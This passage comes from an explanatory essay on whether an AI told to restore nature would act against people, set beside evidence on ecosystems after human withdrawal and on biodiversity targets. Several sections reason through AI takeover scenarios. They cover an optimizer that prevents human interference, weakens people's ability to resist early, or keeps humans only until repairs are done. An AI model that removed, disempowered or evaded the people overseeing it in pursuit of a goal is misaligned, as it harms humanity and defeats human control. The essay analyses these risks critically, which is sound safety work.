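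Uncertainty can also turn a threshold goal into a maximizing one. Suppose the weather makes the stock vary around its average, with a standard deviation of 100 fish. If the average is 800, the stock will be below the threshold about half the time. If the average is 900, the stock will meet the threshold about 84 per cent of the time, but the catch falls to 36. With no fishing, the stock will meet it about 98 per cent of the time. A system that maximizes the probability of meeting the threshold would therefore ban fishing after all. To avoid this, its designers would have to specify how much certainty is enough, as well as how many fish.

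The lake model leaves out other species, pollution and the effects of catching fish of different ages. It also treats fishing as the only thing people do to the lake, so it cannot show whether they also help it, such as by keeping out invasive species.

### Carbon dioxide and the oceans

Russell's climate control system has a threshold goal, which is to restore carbon dioxide to the preindustrial level. That goal is compatible with human existence but doesn't require it. After giving this example in the New York Times, Russell (2019) warned that machines would anticipate how people might interfere and take steps to prevent it. In the article, people are both the source of the carbon dioxide and a threat to the plan.

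Making it impossible for people to touch the controls would stop them from interfering with the system, but it would not reduce the carbon dioxide they produce. Banning one method of removing people would also leave the system with the same reason to look for another. Wells reports Russell's further point that a system forbidden to kill anyone might persuade people to have fewer children, and so reach a world without humans more slowly.

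Removing everyone would be a poor way to fix the climate, though. It would stop new emissions from cars, factories and power stations, but natural processes would take many thousands of years to remove all the extra carbon dioxide already in the air. An AI designed to get quick results would have to remove it with machines or new forests, and people might be useful for that. Russell's example is more convincing as a warning about a badly chosen objective than as a prediction of what a competent AI would do to fix the climate.

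His other example comes from his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC. Delegates at a future climate summit ask an AI to make the oceans less acidic. They know the danger of careless instructions, so they insist that the process produce nothing toxic and harm no fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that does the job quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly die. Russell adds that their disappearance would serve the system's goal, because it would keep the oceans in good condition.

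The quantity of oxygen is questionable. Losing a quarter would be roughly like moving to an altitude of 2,400 metres, where many people live, so the reaction would have to use much more to kill everyone. But the example shows that people's deaths can further a system's goal even if the system never plans them. If a paperclip maker accidentally killed everyone, its score might not change. The same accident would improve the ocean system's long-term result, so that system would have no reason to look for a safer catalyst and some reason not to.

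An environmental optimizer with a broader goal would probably reject this catalyst, because other mammals and birds need oxygen too. That shared need would protect people by coincidence, but it would not protect them from a danger that affected only humans.

According to Prospect, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that such stories require an AI brilliant enough to transform the world but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In his article on superintelligence, Russell answers a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He argues that a machine may understand that its plan causes problems for people, but those problems don't affect its choice if its objective doesn't include them. The ocean system could therefore have understood the delegates and still chosen the same plan.

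Pinker also doubts that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge of everything without testing it first. This is a better objection to Russell's examples, because a climate or ocean system could do much less damage if it had to submit its plans for approval.

### The largest cause and the cheapest remedy

Even a system with a direct reason to change human activity might work on something else first. An optimizer with limited resources weighs the benefit of an action against the resources it requires, and changing the largest cause of a problem often requires a lot of them.

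Suppose a system has the job of preventing the deaths of seabirds on an island. The figures below are invented.

| Cause of death | Deaths a year | Cost of preventing them | Deaths prevented per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing lines | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Rats | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Storms that flood nests | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Fishing kills the most birds, but the system should first protect nests from storms, which are a natural cause, then remove the rats, and only then turn to the fishing boats. Premise 2, that people are the main cause of decline, can therefore be true even when the best first action has nothing to do with how people live today.

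How far the system goes depends on its goal and its budget. If it only has to prevent 40 deaths, it can stop after dealing with the storms and the rats, which uses 6 units. If it has to prevent as many deaths as possible and has 56 units, it will deal with all three causes. Because acting against the fishers uses more of the budget, the system never does so in the first case and does so last in the second.

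A more capable system might invent a fishing line that birds can see and avoid, which would save them without reducing anyone's catch. It might also find easier ways to force people to stop fishing. Because greater ability makes both plans easier, the objection becomes weaker as a defence of present fishing, but not necessarily as a defence of the fishers.

The fishers' ability to resist gives them some protection, as it does for the farmers in the river valley. But a system that plans far ahead also has a reason to weaken that ability early, so that later changes meet less resistance. An environmental optimizer already treats people as a cause of ecological decline, and this could lead it to treat them as interference too.

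An AI with an arbitrary goal would also have reason to consider what it could lose by fighting people. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, a paperclip maker might leave people alone if it expected to lose more paperclips than it gained by fighting them.

### Whether the paperclip maker is more dangerous

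An arbitrary goal can still be dangerous even if it gives an AI no direct reason to act against people. An AI maximizing such a goal could use almost everything as material, including the living world. In *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, plex (2024) argues that a superintelligent AI that wiped out humanity would probably wipe out nature too, because its machines would compete with living things for sunlight and atoms. With advanced technology, it might mine the whole planet and build structures in space to capture much of the Sun's energy.

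An environmental optimizer couldn't do that, at least if its goal concerned the condition of life on Earth, because that goal requires a living planet. This also limits the methods it could use against people, since a nuclear war or a poisoned water supply would damage the life it was trying to protect. A paperclip maker would have no reason to avoid such methods unless they destroyed material it could use.

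Many ecological goals also have a maximum score, unlike the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Under mean species abundance, which compares a site's wildlife with that of an undisturbed site, no site can score above 1. A system that has restored every site to that level cannot improve the total by taking over more land.

A goal with a ceiling can still conflict with human activity. The lake reaches its ceiling of 1,000 fish only when nobody fishes. The system would also have a reason to keep the lake at that level, which could mean keeping fishers away indefinitely. And some measures, such as the Living Planet Index, have no ceiling.

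Which goal is more dangerous to people depends on how powerful the system is. If it can change only a few farms or factories, an ecological goal gives it more reason to interfere with people. But an unlimited arbitrary goal could be worse in a system able to dismantle the planet, because neither people nor anything they live on would be protected. A system that powerful with an ecological goal would at least preserve a world where people could live, even if it had no reason to let them.

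In the comments on plex's article, plex puts the chance of nature surviving an AI takeover that kills all humans below 0.1 per cent. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests around 1 per cent, partly because he is unsure of his own reasoning. He thinks an imperfect AI might still value conservation, which is a reasonably simple goal that many people share, and that one planet would be a tiny fraction of the resources it could expect to control. These numbers are personal guesses about systems whose goals went wrong by accident, so they are little help in judging a system deliberately built to protect nature.

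Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks human extinction is unlikely even if a misaligned AI takes over, because the AI might be slightly kind or have reasons to trade. If he is right, the danger to people from an arbitrary goal is also smaller than plex assumes.

### Whether an AI would conserve people

Some people hope that a powerful AI would look after humanity as humans try to look after endangered species. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mainly expect an AI to end up with strange desires of its own and no humanlike wish to conserve anything, but they also doubt that such a wish would turn out well for people.

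Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human conservation is selective. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little attention. Many would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. If people had the technology, they might also alter parasites whose young eat their way out of living animals, so that the hosts felt less pain. An AI with a similar drive might keep humans but change whatever it disliked about them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a new breed of people with music or loneliness removed.

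Their reply shows that a wish to conserve doesn't guarantee a good future, though it doesn't show that the result must be bad. The comparison looks worse for people if the AI is an environmental optimizer. Humans are like the pandas in the hopeful version, but to an AI protecting the rest of nature, they might be more like the rats on the seabird island, a common species that endangers rarer ones. Conservationists generally kill the rats. They have other values that stop them from treating people the same way, but an environmental optimizer would lack those values.

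Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would probably have to care about human flourishing in particular, at least a little. The lake example suggests how much might be enough. Suppose the system's score is the number of fish in the lake plus *w* points for every fish that people catch each year. Keeping the stock one fish below its maximum of 1,000 allows a catch of about 0.4 fish a year. This raises the score only if 0.4 × *w* is more than the one point lost, so *w* has to be above 2.5. At *w* = 2 the system gives some weight to people's catch but still bans all fishing. At *w* = 5 it keeps 750 fish in the lake and lets people catch 75 a year.

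The calculation assumes that every fish caught is worth the same, but a hungry family needs its first few fish far more than a restaurant needs another delivery. A system that gave extra weight to urgent needs could allow some fishing even if it gave little weight to the rest of the catch.

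## What happens to ecosystems when people withdraw

In the lake model, the fish recover fully once fishing stops, because fishing is the only human activity in it. In real ecosystems, people do many things at once, and some of them help. Researchers have studied whether nature improves when people withdraw, both in places people left altogether and in places where they stopped a single activity.

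These cases test an extreme version of premise 3, the claim that changing human activity is among the most effective ways to improve nature's condition. They also show what happens when people stop helping wildlife, which the simulation by Capdevila and colleagues left out.

### The Chernobyl exclusion zone

After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, the Soviet authorities moved about 116,000 people out of a surrounding zone of 4,200 square kilometres in what are now Ukraine and Belarus. *Long-term census data reveal abundant wildlife populations at Chernobyl* (Deryabina, Kuchmel and colleagues, 2015) covers the large mammals in the Belarusian half. Helicopter surveys showed that moose, roe deer and wild boar increased between one and ten years after the accident, even though moose and boar were declining rapidly elsewhere in the former Soviet Union.

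By 2005–2010, moose, boar, roe deer and red deer were about as common in the evacuated Chernobyl exclusion zone as in four uncontaminated nature reserves in Belarus. Wolves were more than seven times as common in the zone. Because wolves eat deer and boar, the comparison slightly understates how well those animals did in the absence of people.

For *The Chornobyl Exclusion Zone as a wildlife refuge* (2026), Kudrenko, Bischof and colleagues placed automatic cameras at 174 sites in northern Ukraine. Half the sites were in the Ukrainian part of the zone, and the rest were in nature reserves, national parks and unprotected land. The zone had all 13 wild mammal species that the cameras recorded, more than any other area. The team estimated that lynx used 74 per cent of sites in the zone but only 19 per cent in two reserves further west. The smaller protected areas did no better than the unprotected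 land beside them.

The zone's size may explain part of its advantage, since lynx and wolves need a lot of connected habitat. It also had far more cameras than any other area, which made rare species easier to find. People also brought some of the wildlife there. The zone's Przewalski's horses, which numbered about 120 in 2021, come from a group released in 1998 and 1999.

Scientists still disagree about how much the radiation harms wildlife. Deryabina and colleagues counted tracks in the snow along 35 routes and found no link between contamination and the number of mammals. But *Dose reconstruction supports the interpretation of decreased abundance of mammals*, a re-analysis of tracks from 161 sites, found fewer mammals where the dose was higher. According to *Unusual evolution of tree frog populations in the Chernobyl exclusion zone*, other studies have reported declines in birds and insects.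 If radiation does reduce the number of mammals, people's departure must have helped them even more than the counts suggest. The counts provide little information about smaller animals and plants.

### Reefs where people stopped fishing

At sea, people can stop fishing without anyone having to move. In a no-take marine reserve, the rules ban all fishing.

One of the most successful reserves is Cabo Pulmo in Mexico's Gulf of California, which became a national park in 1995. Aburto-Oropeza, Erisman and colleagues (2011), in *Large Recovery of Fish Biomass in a No-Take Marine Reserve*, surveyed its reefs in 1999 and 2009. Between the surveys, fish biomass (the total weight of fish) rose from 0.75 to 4.24 tonnes per hectare, an increase of 463 per cent. The biomass of top predators increased more than tenfold. Fish biomass did not change significantly in the Gulf's fished areas or in its other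 no-take zones. The divers visited only two Cabo Pulmo reefs in 1999 and eleven in 2009, but the two they visited both times showed a similar increase.

Officially, only about a third of the park is a no-take zone, but families living in Cabo Pulmo, a village of about 100 people, extended the fishing ban to nearly all of it and help enforce it. Aburto-Oropeza and colleagues think this local effort is a large part of why the park succeeded where other reserves in the Gulf failed, although it also had natural advantages such as intact coral.

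Most reserves achieve less than Cabo Pulmo, and estimates of their benefit depend on which waters they are compared with. Sala and Giakoumi (2017), in *No-take marine reserves are the most effective protected areas in the ocean*, reported that fish biomass was on average 670 per cent greater in reserves than in adjacent unprotected waters. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of protection if governments tend to create reserves where fish are already plentiful. Gill, Lester and colleagues (2024), in *A diverse portfolio of marine protected areas can better advance global conservation*, matched protected places with comparable unprotected ones, using more than 14,000 surveys in and around 216 protected areas. They estimated that fish biomass was 58.2 per cent greater in no-take areas and 12.6 per cent greater in areas that allowed some fishing. For temperate Australia, Clausius, Edgar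 and colleagues (2025), in *Habitat and local factors influence fish biomass recovery in marine protected areas*, estimated a gain of 34 per cent under full protection and none under partial protection.

The benefit of people withdrawing also depends on how it is measured. Smith, Lopazanski and colleagues (2025), in *Conservation benefits of a large marine protected area network*, compared 59 protected areas in California with nearby fished waters. Their results imply about 64 per cent more biomass of fished species in the no-take areas, but no increase in the number or diversity of species. This would give an environmental optimizer a strong reason to ban fishing in California's waters if it judged success by biomass, but almost no reason if it judged success by the number of local species.

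Some zones of Australia's Great Barrier Reef ban fishing, and others ban people from entering. *Detecting conservation benefits of marine reserves on remote reefs* reports that both kinds of zone generally had more biomass of the species people fish for than fished areas did, up to five times as much. Banning entry had no detectable effect beyond that of banning fishing. Poaching may have hidden a difference, but the result suggests that the fish benefited from the end of fishing and gained little or nothing from the absence of people.

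### The lockdowns of 2020

The COVID-19 lockdowns kept many people at home while roads, farms and buildings stayed where they were. This let researchers study the effect of people's movements separately from that of what they had built.

*Behavioral responses of terrestrial mammals to COVID-19 lockdowns* (Tucker, Schipper and colleagues, 2023) compared the GPS tracks of 2,300 mammals from 43 species during the first lockdowns with tracks from the same weeks of 2019. On average, neither the distance the animals travelled over ten days nor their distance from roads clearly changed. Under the strictest lockdowns, though, the length of their longer ten-day journeys increased by 73 per cent. Where lockdowns were looser, these journeys were shorter than in 2019, perhaps because more people were visiting parks and other green spaces. In heavily developed areas, animals were 36 per cent closer to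 roads during the lockdowns.

*Understanding mammal avoidance of human settlements*, based on tracking data from 586 mammals, found that during lockdown the animals avoided buildings less than before in heavily developed areas but not elsewhere.

Burton, Beirne and colleagues (2024), in *Mammal responses to global changes in human activity vary by trophic group*, used camera traps from 102 projects in 21 countries to compare periods when more and fewer people were about. Across 163 species, the average change in animal activity was close to zero. But carnivores were less active when there were more people, while large herbivores were more active, possibly because people keep predators away. With more people about, animal activity fell by 6 per cent in less developed areas and rose by 25 per cent in developed ones, where animals also became more nocturnal. Sensitive species such as the wolverine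 were already missing from the developed areas, so the animals there were probably those that tolerate people best.

Some animals did worse during the lockdowns. Balčiauskas, Stratford and colleagues (2023), in *Lockdown’s Silver Lining?*, found that vehicle collisions with mammals in Lithuanian towns rose so much that the country's total for 2020 and 2021 was higher than expected, even though collisions on one main road fell by 75 to 90 per cent in some months. Illegal hunting also increased in some places because of reduced enforcement, according to *Animal-vehicle collisions during the COVID-19 lockdown in early 2020*.

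These studies, mostly done in Europe and North America, measured animal behavior over weeks or months, so they cannot show whether populations would have grown if people had stayed indoors for years.

### Land that people stop farming

Daskalova and Kamp (2023), in *Abandoning land transforms biodiversity*, estimate that people have abandoned up to 400 million hectares of farmland since the 1950s, an area about half the size of Australia. They argue that abandonment can help or harm biodiversity, depending on the place and on what happens to the land next.

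When people abandon a field, trees grow back and forest species often benefit, but species that live on grazed or mown land often decline. In a hay meadow, for example, mowing keeps tall grasses and shrubs from shading out smaller plants. When mowing stops, the smaller plants disappear, along with many of the insects that feed on them. In Kazakhstan the sociable lapwing, a critically endangered bird, nests mainly on grassland that livestock from nearby villages have grazed short.

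Japan is a good place to study the effects of depopulation because many of its rural areas have been losing people for decades. *Biodiversity change under human depopulation in Japan* (Uchida, Matanle and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of birds, butterflies, fireflies, frogs and plants from 158 sites. Biodiversity was declining at most sites, whether the local population was growing or shrinking, and was more stable where the population was steady. A shrinking population was not enough to bring wildlife back, though the study does not prove that losing people causes the decline, since land use and temperature were also changing.

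The benefits seen on abandoned land may be smaller than they would be if the land stayed abandoned. Crawford, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Rural land abandonment is too ephemeral to provide major benefits for biodiversity and climate*, followed abandoned cropland at 11 sites on four continents and found that people started farming it again after about 14 years on average, long before a forest could mature.

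Some species that now depend on farming lived in Europe before there were farms. Wild cattle, wild horses and natural fires probably kept parts of the land open for them. People later exterminated the wild cattle, and livestock replaced them as grazers. An optimizer could try to restore the older system by releasing large grazing animals, as people did with the horses at Chernobyl. But until the new herds were large enough, removing the farmers would leave these species without the grazing they need.

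### Species that need continuing care

Biologists call a species conservation-reliant if it would still need human management after its population recovered. In *Conservation-reliant species and the future of conservation* (2010), Scott, Goble and colleagues reviewed the recovery plans for species listed under the US Endangered Species Act and concluded that 84 per cent of the species were conservation-reliant.

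Kirtland's warbler, a small songbird that breeds mainly in Michigan, nests under young jack pines. Wildfires used to clear old forest and let young pines grow, but people now put the fires out, so forestry agencies cut and replant the trees. For decades they also trapped cowbirds, which lay their eggs in the warblers' nests. The warbler recovered enough for the US government to take it off the endangered list in 2019, on the understanding that its management would continue.

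Not all of the species in the 84 per cent would necessarily be worse off without people. California condors need care partly because they swallow fragments of lead bullets when they eat animals that hunters have shot. If the hunters left, the condors would eventually stop needing treatment for lead poisoning. Wildfires might return to Michigan if nobody put them out, but a small population of warblers could die out before enough young forest had grown.

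An optimizer would therefore need to know why each species depends on human care. Guarding rhinoceroses from poachers is essential while there are poachers, but it would be unnecessary in a world without people. Conservation work would be missed only where it counters threats that would continue after people had gone.

### Introduced predators on islands

Introduced predators are one of those threats, and they don't leave when people do. Even at Chernobyl, several hundred descendants of the dogs that residents left behind now live around the power plant and in the abandoned towns, as *The Chornobyl Dogs* describes.

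On islands, rats and cats can wipe out birds and reptiles that evolved without such predators. If everyone left an island with rats on it, the rats would go on eating eggs and chicks.

People have learned to reverse this. In a typical campaign, helicopters drop poisoned bait over the whole island, because a single surviving pair of rats could restore the population. In *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016) found evidence that 236 native species had benefited from eradications on 181 islands, while only seven had suffered. This count may be too favourable, because researchers are more likely to monitor and report on campaigns that went well, but there is little doubt that the method works.

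Removing a harmful species can also cause damage. On Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, conservation workers killed the last cats in 2000 to protect seabirds. Rabbits then multiplied rapidly and stripped much of the vegetation, although a rabbit disease that was losing its effect probably contributed. A second campaign had cleared the island of rabbits, rats and mice by 2014. A simulation that simply subtracted one harmful species would not have predicted the surge in rabbits.

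### Damage that continues after its cause

Ecosystems can also respond to damage long after it happens. A forest may lose some of its birds years after loggers cut down half the trees, because the remaining half is too small to support them all.

Cornford, Spooner and colleagues (2023), in *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change*, used records of 1,751 bird and mammal populations to measure how long populations take to respond to environmental change. For each population, they calculated how fast temperature and land use had changed over earlier periods, going back up to 49 years. They then tested which combination of delays best explained whether populations were growing or shrinking.

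| | Delay after land-use change | Delay after warming |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 3 years | 14 years |
| Mammals | 9 years | 45 years |

Larger species generally took longer to respond. Small birds responded to warming after 13 years and large ones after 40. Hunting and collecting had immediate effects, so ending them should help right away. Cornford and colleagues project that changes before 2010 will keep affecting bird and mammal populations until 2050.

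The evidence that delays exist is stronger than the evidence for their length. For birds, the data also gave some support to a delay of 41 years after warming. The estimated effect of warming was positive for some groups and negative for others, and it varied with the assumed delay.

Marine reserves have a similar limit. A fishing ban does not stop the water from warming, though it may help fish cope. *Marine protected areas promote stability of reef fish communities under climate warming* compared 357 protected sites with 747 open ones and found that protection reduced the effects of marine heatwaves.

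### What an optimizer would learn from this

The evidence supports premise 3 best where people stop an activity that directly kills animals. Fish and large mammals can then recover within a decade or two. The case for removing people is much weaker. Where researchers could separate the effect of removing people from the effect of ending the activity, as on the Great Barrier Reef, nearly all the benefit came from ending the activity.

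The effects of a sudden and complete withdrawal would differ between the five direct drivers.

| Direct driver | What would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Land and sea use | Clearing, ploughing and building | Delayed losses from past clearing, and the loss of grazed and mown habitats |
| Exploitation | Fishing, hunting and logging | Very little |
| Climate change | Greenhouse gas emissions from human activity | High temperatures for centuries, and delayed responses to past warming |
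| Pollution | Most new pollution | Harm from long-lasting chemicals and leaks from untended sites |
| Invasive species | New introductions through trade and travel | The spread of species already introduced |

If people withdrew, climate change and invasive species would keep doing damage. People are the main cause of both, but at present only people can deliberately repair the harm, for example by poisoning invasive rats on an island or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Forests and oceans would absorb some of the carbon dioxide without human help, but slowly.

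Suppose human activity does 30 points of damage to nature, while conservation work prevents 8 points of damage that would happen even without people. Removing everyone would gain 30 points and lose 8, for a net gain of 22. Ending the human damage but keeping the conservation work would gain the full 30. An optimizer with these two options would choose the second, which keeps the people who do the conservation work.

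This reason for protecting people applies only to those the optimizer needs, and only while there is something to repair. The optimizer would need rangers, ecologists and helicopter pilots, along with everyone who feeds them and makes their equipment, but probably not 8 billion people.

### Whether an AI could do the repair work

A capable AI might take over the repairs itself. In the example, if machines could do half the conservation work, removing everyone would gain 26 points. If they could do all of it, removing everyone would gain 30, as much as keeping the people who do the repairs. The optimizer would then have no ecological reason to prefer either option.

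Machines already do some of this work. In Australia, conservationists use a device called the Felixer, which uses sensors to tell feral cats and foxes from native animals. It sprays the cats and foxes with a poisonous gel, which they swallow when they lick their fur. People still have to build the device, put it in the right place and refill it.

Other jobs would be harder to automate. Clearing rats from a small island takes one well-planned campaign, but nobody knows how to clear them from a continent. Removing enough carbon dioxide to cool the planet would take a huge industry with its own mines, factories and power stations. The AI would also need electricity and replacement computer chips, which people currently provide. If everyone left suddenly, the AI and the repair machines would soon stop working.

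An AI that depends on human industry has a strong reason not to remove people, even if it cares only about nature. An AI that could run its own industry would not have that reason, but it would have to make sure that its mines and factories did less damage than the ones they replaced, since ecological harm counts the same whether machines or people cause it.

An optimizer that planned far ahead might also keep people only until they had finished repairs such as clearing islands of rats, building up herds of wild grazing animals and lowering carbon dioxide levels. The ecological case against a sudden human withdrawal is therefore much stronger than the case against a slow one.

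## Whether ecological goals can be met with people present

An environmental optimizer could look for a way for people to live that does less damage, rather than leaving them to live as they do now or removing them. According to premise 5, no available arrangement of this kind gives both sides enough. Researchers have used computer models to test a similar idea, that the world can feed a growing population and still reverse the decline of nature. The results suggest that it can, at least for damage from land use. It is less clear that governments will do what the models assume, or that the result would satisfy an optimizer.

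### How the models fit together

David Leclère of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria led the best-known study of this kind, which appeared in 2020. Leclère, Obersteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Towards pathways bending the curve of terrestrial biodiversity trends*, explain how the team connected models of farming to models of wildlife. Each run has three steps:

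1. The researchers choose a scenario, which is a set of assumptions about things like population, diets, trade and crop yields.
2. A land-use model estimates how much food, timber and bioenergy people will want and where they will produce it. It draws a world map of land use for each decade up to 2100, in grid cells about 55 kilometres wide at the equator.
3. A biodiversity model estimates the condition of nature from each map.

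The team used four land-use models and eight biodiversity models so that the results would not depend on any single model. In a later presentation, *Reversing terrestrial biodiversity declines due to habitat loss*, Leclère, Obersteiner and colleagues (2019) list ten biodiversity indices, which, combined with the four land-use models, give 40 results for each scenario. The indices include mean species abundance, the Biodiversity Intactness Index, the Living Planet Index, and estimates of how much habitat each species has left and how many species survive.

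In some scenarios the land-use models also follow two conservation rules. From 2020, nobody may change land use in a way that harms nature inside a large network of reserves, wilderness and other important sites. And everywhere, landowners receive a subsidy for changes that help nature and pay a tax on changes that harm it. The ecological gain from a change is roughly

gain = area × priority × (intactness after − intactness before)

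Intactness is each land-use type's score on the Biodiversity Intactness Index. Priority runs from 0 to 1 and is higher in places with many species or with species that live almost nowhere else.

Suppose 100 hectares of cropland with an intactness of 0.5 could become woodland with an intactness of 0.8, in a place with a priority of 0.4. The gain is 100 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 points. At a subsidy of $1,000 a point, the owner will restore the woodland if the crops are worth less than $12,000. The best fields stay in use because their harvest is worth more than the subsidy. An environmental optimizer puts no value on the harvest, so the harvest would give it no reason to spare those fields.

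### What it takes to reverse the decline

In the reference scenario, recent trends continue. The population peaks at 9.4 billion around 2070, and demand for land-based products grows by more than 70 per cent over the century. Farmland expands by more than 400 million hectares, mostly replacing forest in Latin America and other natural land in Africa.

The most ambitious scenarios combine six measures.

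| Measure | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Protection | About 40% of land from 2020, up from 15% |
| Restoration | About 8% of land by 2050 |
| Crop yields | Poorer countries quickly catch up with richer ones |
| Trade | Fewer barriers to trade in farm products |
| Food waste | Half as much by 2050, from harvest to household |
| Diet | Half as much meat by 2050, except in regions that eat little |

The restoration figure is an average across models, whose estimates ranged from 2.7 million square kilometres, about the size of Argentina, to 14.7 million, about one and a half times the size of Canada.

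Protection and restoration alone still left almost half of the expected losses, according to *Bending the curve of biodiversity loss* (2020), IIASA's summary of the study. In some models the decline never reversed, and in others it often reversed only after 2050. Protection and restoration might also raise food prices, because they take land away from farming. With all six measures, recovery began by 2050 and food prices were no longer a problem.

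Even in the best case, about a third of the losses otherwise expected would still happen under the full package, according to Pittwater Online News (2020), an Australian community news site. Nature would then slowly start to recover.

None of the six measures reduces the number of people or requires anyone to eat fewer calories, which is the best evidence against premise 5. But people in much of the world would have to give up half their meat within 30 years, and many would resist, so the scenario does little to weaken premise 4.

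Later work supports the same conclusion. *Assessing ambitious nature conservation strategies in a below 2-degree and food-secure world* compared setting aside half the Earth for nature with making more room for nature in places people use. The first strategy did more for regions that are still natural, and the second did more for farmland and fresh water. Both increased the risk of food shortages, and neither restored biodiversity unless the researchers combined it with action on climate change, less food waste and fewer animal products.

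Farmland could also hold more wildlife. *Projected landscape-scale repercussions of global action for climate and biodiversity protection* found that at least 20 per cent of farmed landscapes could be semi-natural habitat without lowering farm productivity, mainly if farmers moved some cropland outside conservation priority areas.

### What the models leave out

Aschi and colleagues identified 138 scenarios in the research, only nine of which reversed ecological decline. Most of the others assumed no new conservation policies, so a fairer comparison is with the 49 that assumed new ones. The table shows the median changes the team found between 2015 and 2050. A minus sign means nature's condition gets worse.

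| Type of measure | Current trends continue | Decline reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance of species | −9.1% | +2.3% |
| Where species live | −7.7% | +7.2% |
| Risk of extinction | −8.0% | +6.2% |

Even these small gains may be overestimated. Almost all the scenarios that reverse the decline account only for land use. Just two of the papers behind them include climate change, and none of the 57 papers in the review includes invasive species. Only five of the papers are mainly about life in water, so the models provide very little evidence on whether people could keep fishing.

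The choice of indicator also makes the results look more favorable. When a paper reported several indicators, Aschi and colleagues generally classified its scenarios by the one that performed best. In one scenario, mean species abundance rose while the Living Planet Index continued to fall, though more slowly than it would have otherwise.

Most biodiversity models probably exaggerate the effects of climate change because they overlook local populations' ability to adapt. Still, *Bending the curve of biodiversity loss needs urgent, integrated and transformative action* (Leclère and Leadley, 2022) concludes that the decline will not reverse unless the world meets the Paris Agreement's climate targets.

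The scenarios also assume that people cooperate. In most of them, people in rich countries eat far less meat and farmers in sub-Saharan Africa get much better harvests. Leclère and Leadley acknowledge that vested interests contest some of these changes. The models can show that there is enough land, but they can't show that people will agree to use it this way.

### Whether conservation works in practice

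Real conservation projects test part of what the scenarios assume. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) combined 186 studies covering 665 trials of measures such as protected areas, habitat restoration and control of invasive species. Each trial compared results over time with a suitable comparison where nobody had acted. In two-thirds of cases, conservation improved the state of biodiversity or at least slowed its decline.

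A slower decline counts as a success here, so a project that cuts a population's yearly loss from 10 to 5 per cent succeeds even though the population will still halve in about 14 years. The trials may also miss damage that moves elsewhere. When a government protects one forest, loggers may cut down another, and a study of the first forest might not include that loss.

The synthesis therefore shows that the methods usually work where people use them, but not that enough people are using them. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Assessing the scale of biodiversity collapse* similarly says that the effect depends on how large the projects are, how long they last and whether the pressures on nature fall at the same time.

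IUCN's *Programme de l'UICN 2026-2029* (2025) reports that protected and conserved areas worldwide have grown about sixfold since 1950, and that bird and mammal extinction rates would have been three to four times higher without conservation. Despite this large effect, nature continued to decline because the pressures on it were larger still. The trials synthesis's lead author draws the same lesson in the University of Oxford's *Conservation actions are effective at halting and reversing biodiversity loss*, where she calls for far more money for conservation and for action on unsustainable consumption and production.

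### The 2030 targets after Yerevan

In December 2022, 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. It commits them to halting and reversing biodiversity loss by 2030 and sets 23 targets, such as protecting 30 per cent of land and sea.

Governments reviewed their progress for the first time in October 2026, at a UN conference in Yerevan, Armenia. The world is off track to meet the targets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Delegates responded with the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities that includes cutting harmful subsidies and giving developing countries more support.

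A draft of the progress report, released in July, scored every target from 0 to 1 (Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar, 2026, *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030*). Only the target on limiting the effects of climate change on biodiversity reached the top quarter of the scale. Progress was especially slow on indirect drivers, such as harmful business practices and the subsidies that promote them.

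Money is a large part of the problem. The framework calls for at least $200 billion a year for biodiversity by 2030, but countries reported raising $186.4 billion over four years, or about $47 billion a year. The conference produced nearly $2 billion in new funding, about 1 per cent of the annual target. Just 22 countries reported an average of $67 billion a year in subsidies that harm biodiversity, and global estimates run into trillions. Only 5 per cent of countries have set a numerical target for reducing these subsidies.

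These figures are based mostly on governments' own reports. *A Critical Year for Nature* (2026) calls for an independent mechanism to track governments' efforts and results, and describes action so far as "highly insufficient".

### Two explanations for the failure

The failure to meet the targets could mean that the goals are impossible with so many people on the planet, or that they are possible but governments have not done what they agreed to do.

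The trials suggest that conservation usually succeeds where governments pay for it and carry it out, which would be unlikely if the goals were impossible. Most governments have not tried the full set of measures, so their failure is weak evidence of what would happen if they did. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* quotes Cristina Eghenter, a policy expert at WWF, who blames low national ambition and a lack of capacity to carry out the plans. People could fix both problems without reducing the population.

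But the second explanation offers limited reassurance, because governments also failed to meet any of the previous decade's targets. According to the draft report, several countries blame "entrenched interests and political barriers" for the lack of subsidy reform. If this continues, the arrangement in the scenarios will be physically possible but never available, and premise 5 is about available arrangements. Although people can see their governments' inaction as a choice, an optimizer would estimate how likely it was to change, as it would for any other fact about the world.

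Delay can also make ecological goals physically impossible to meet, even if the obstacles were only political at first. NatureFinance's *The urgency of biodiversity action* (2022) estimates that waiting ten years instead of acting immediately would probably double the cost and make it infeasible to stabilize biodiversity intactness even at today's degraded level. The exact figures depend on the model, but it is hard to dispute that waiting makes recovery more difficult, since land that people clear in the meantime has to recover from a worse condition and extinct species don't come back.

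### Whether people can live well with less damage

Under both explanations, economic growth might eventually undo the gains even if governments meet their targets. Economists call the separation of economic growth from environmental damage "decoupling". It is relative if damage grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if damage falls while the economy grows. Protecting nature requires absolute decoupling, because under relative decoupling total damage still grows, even though each unit of output causes less of it.

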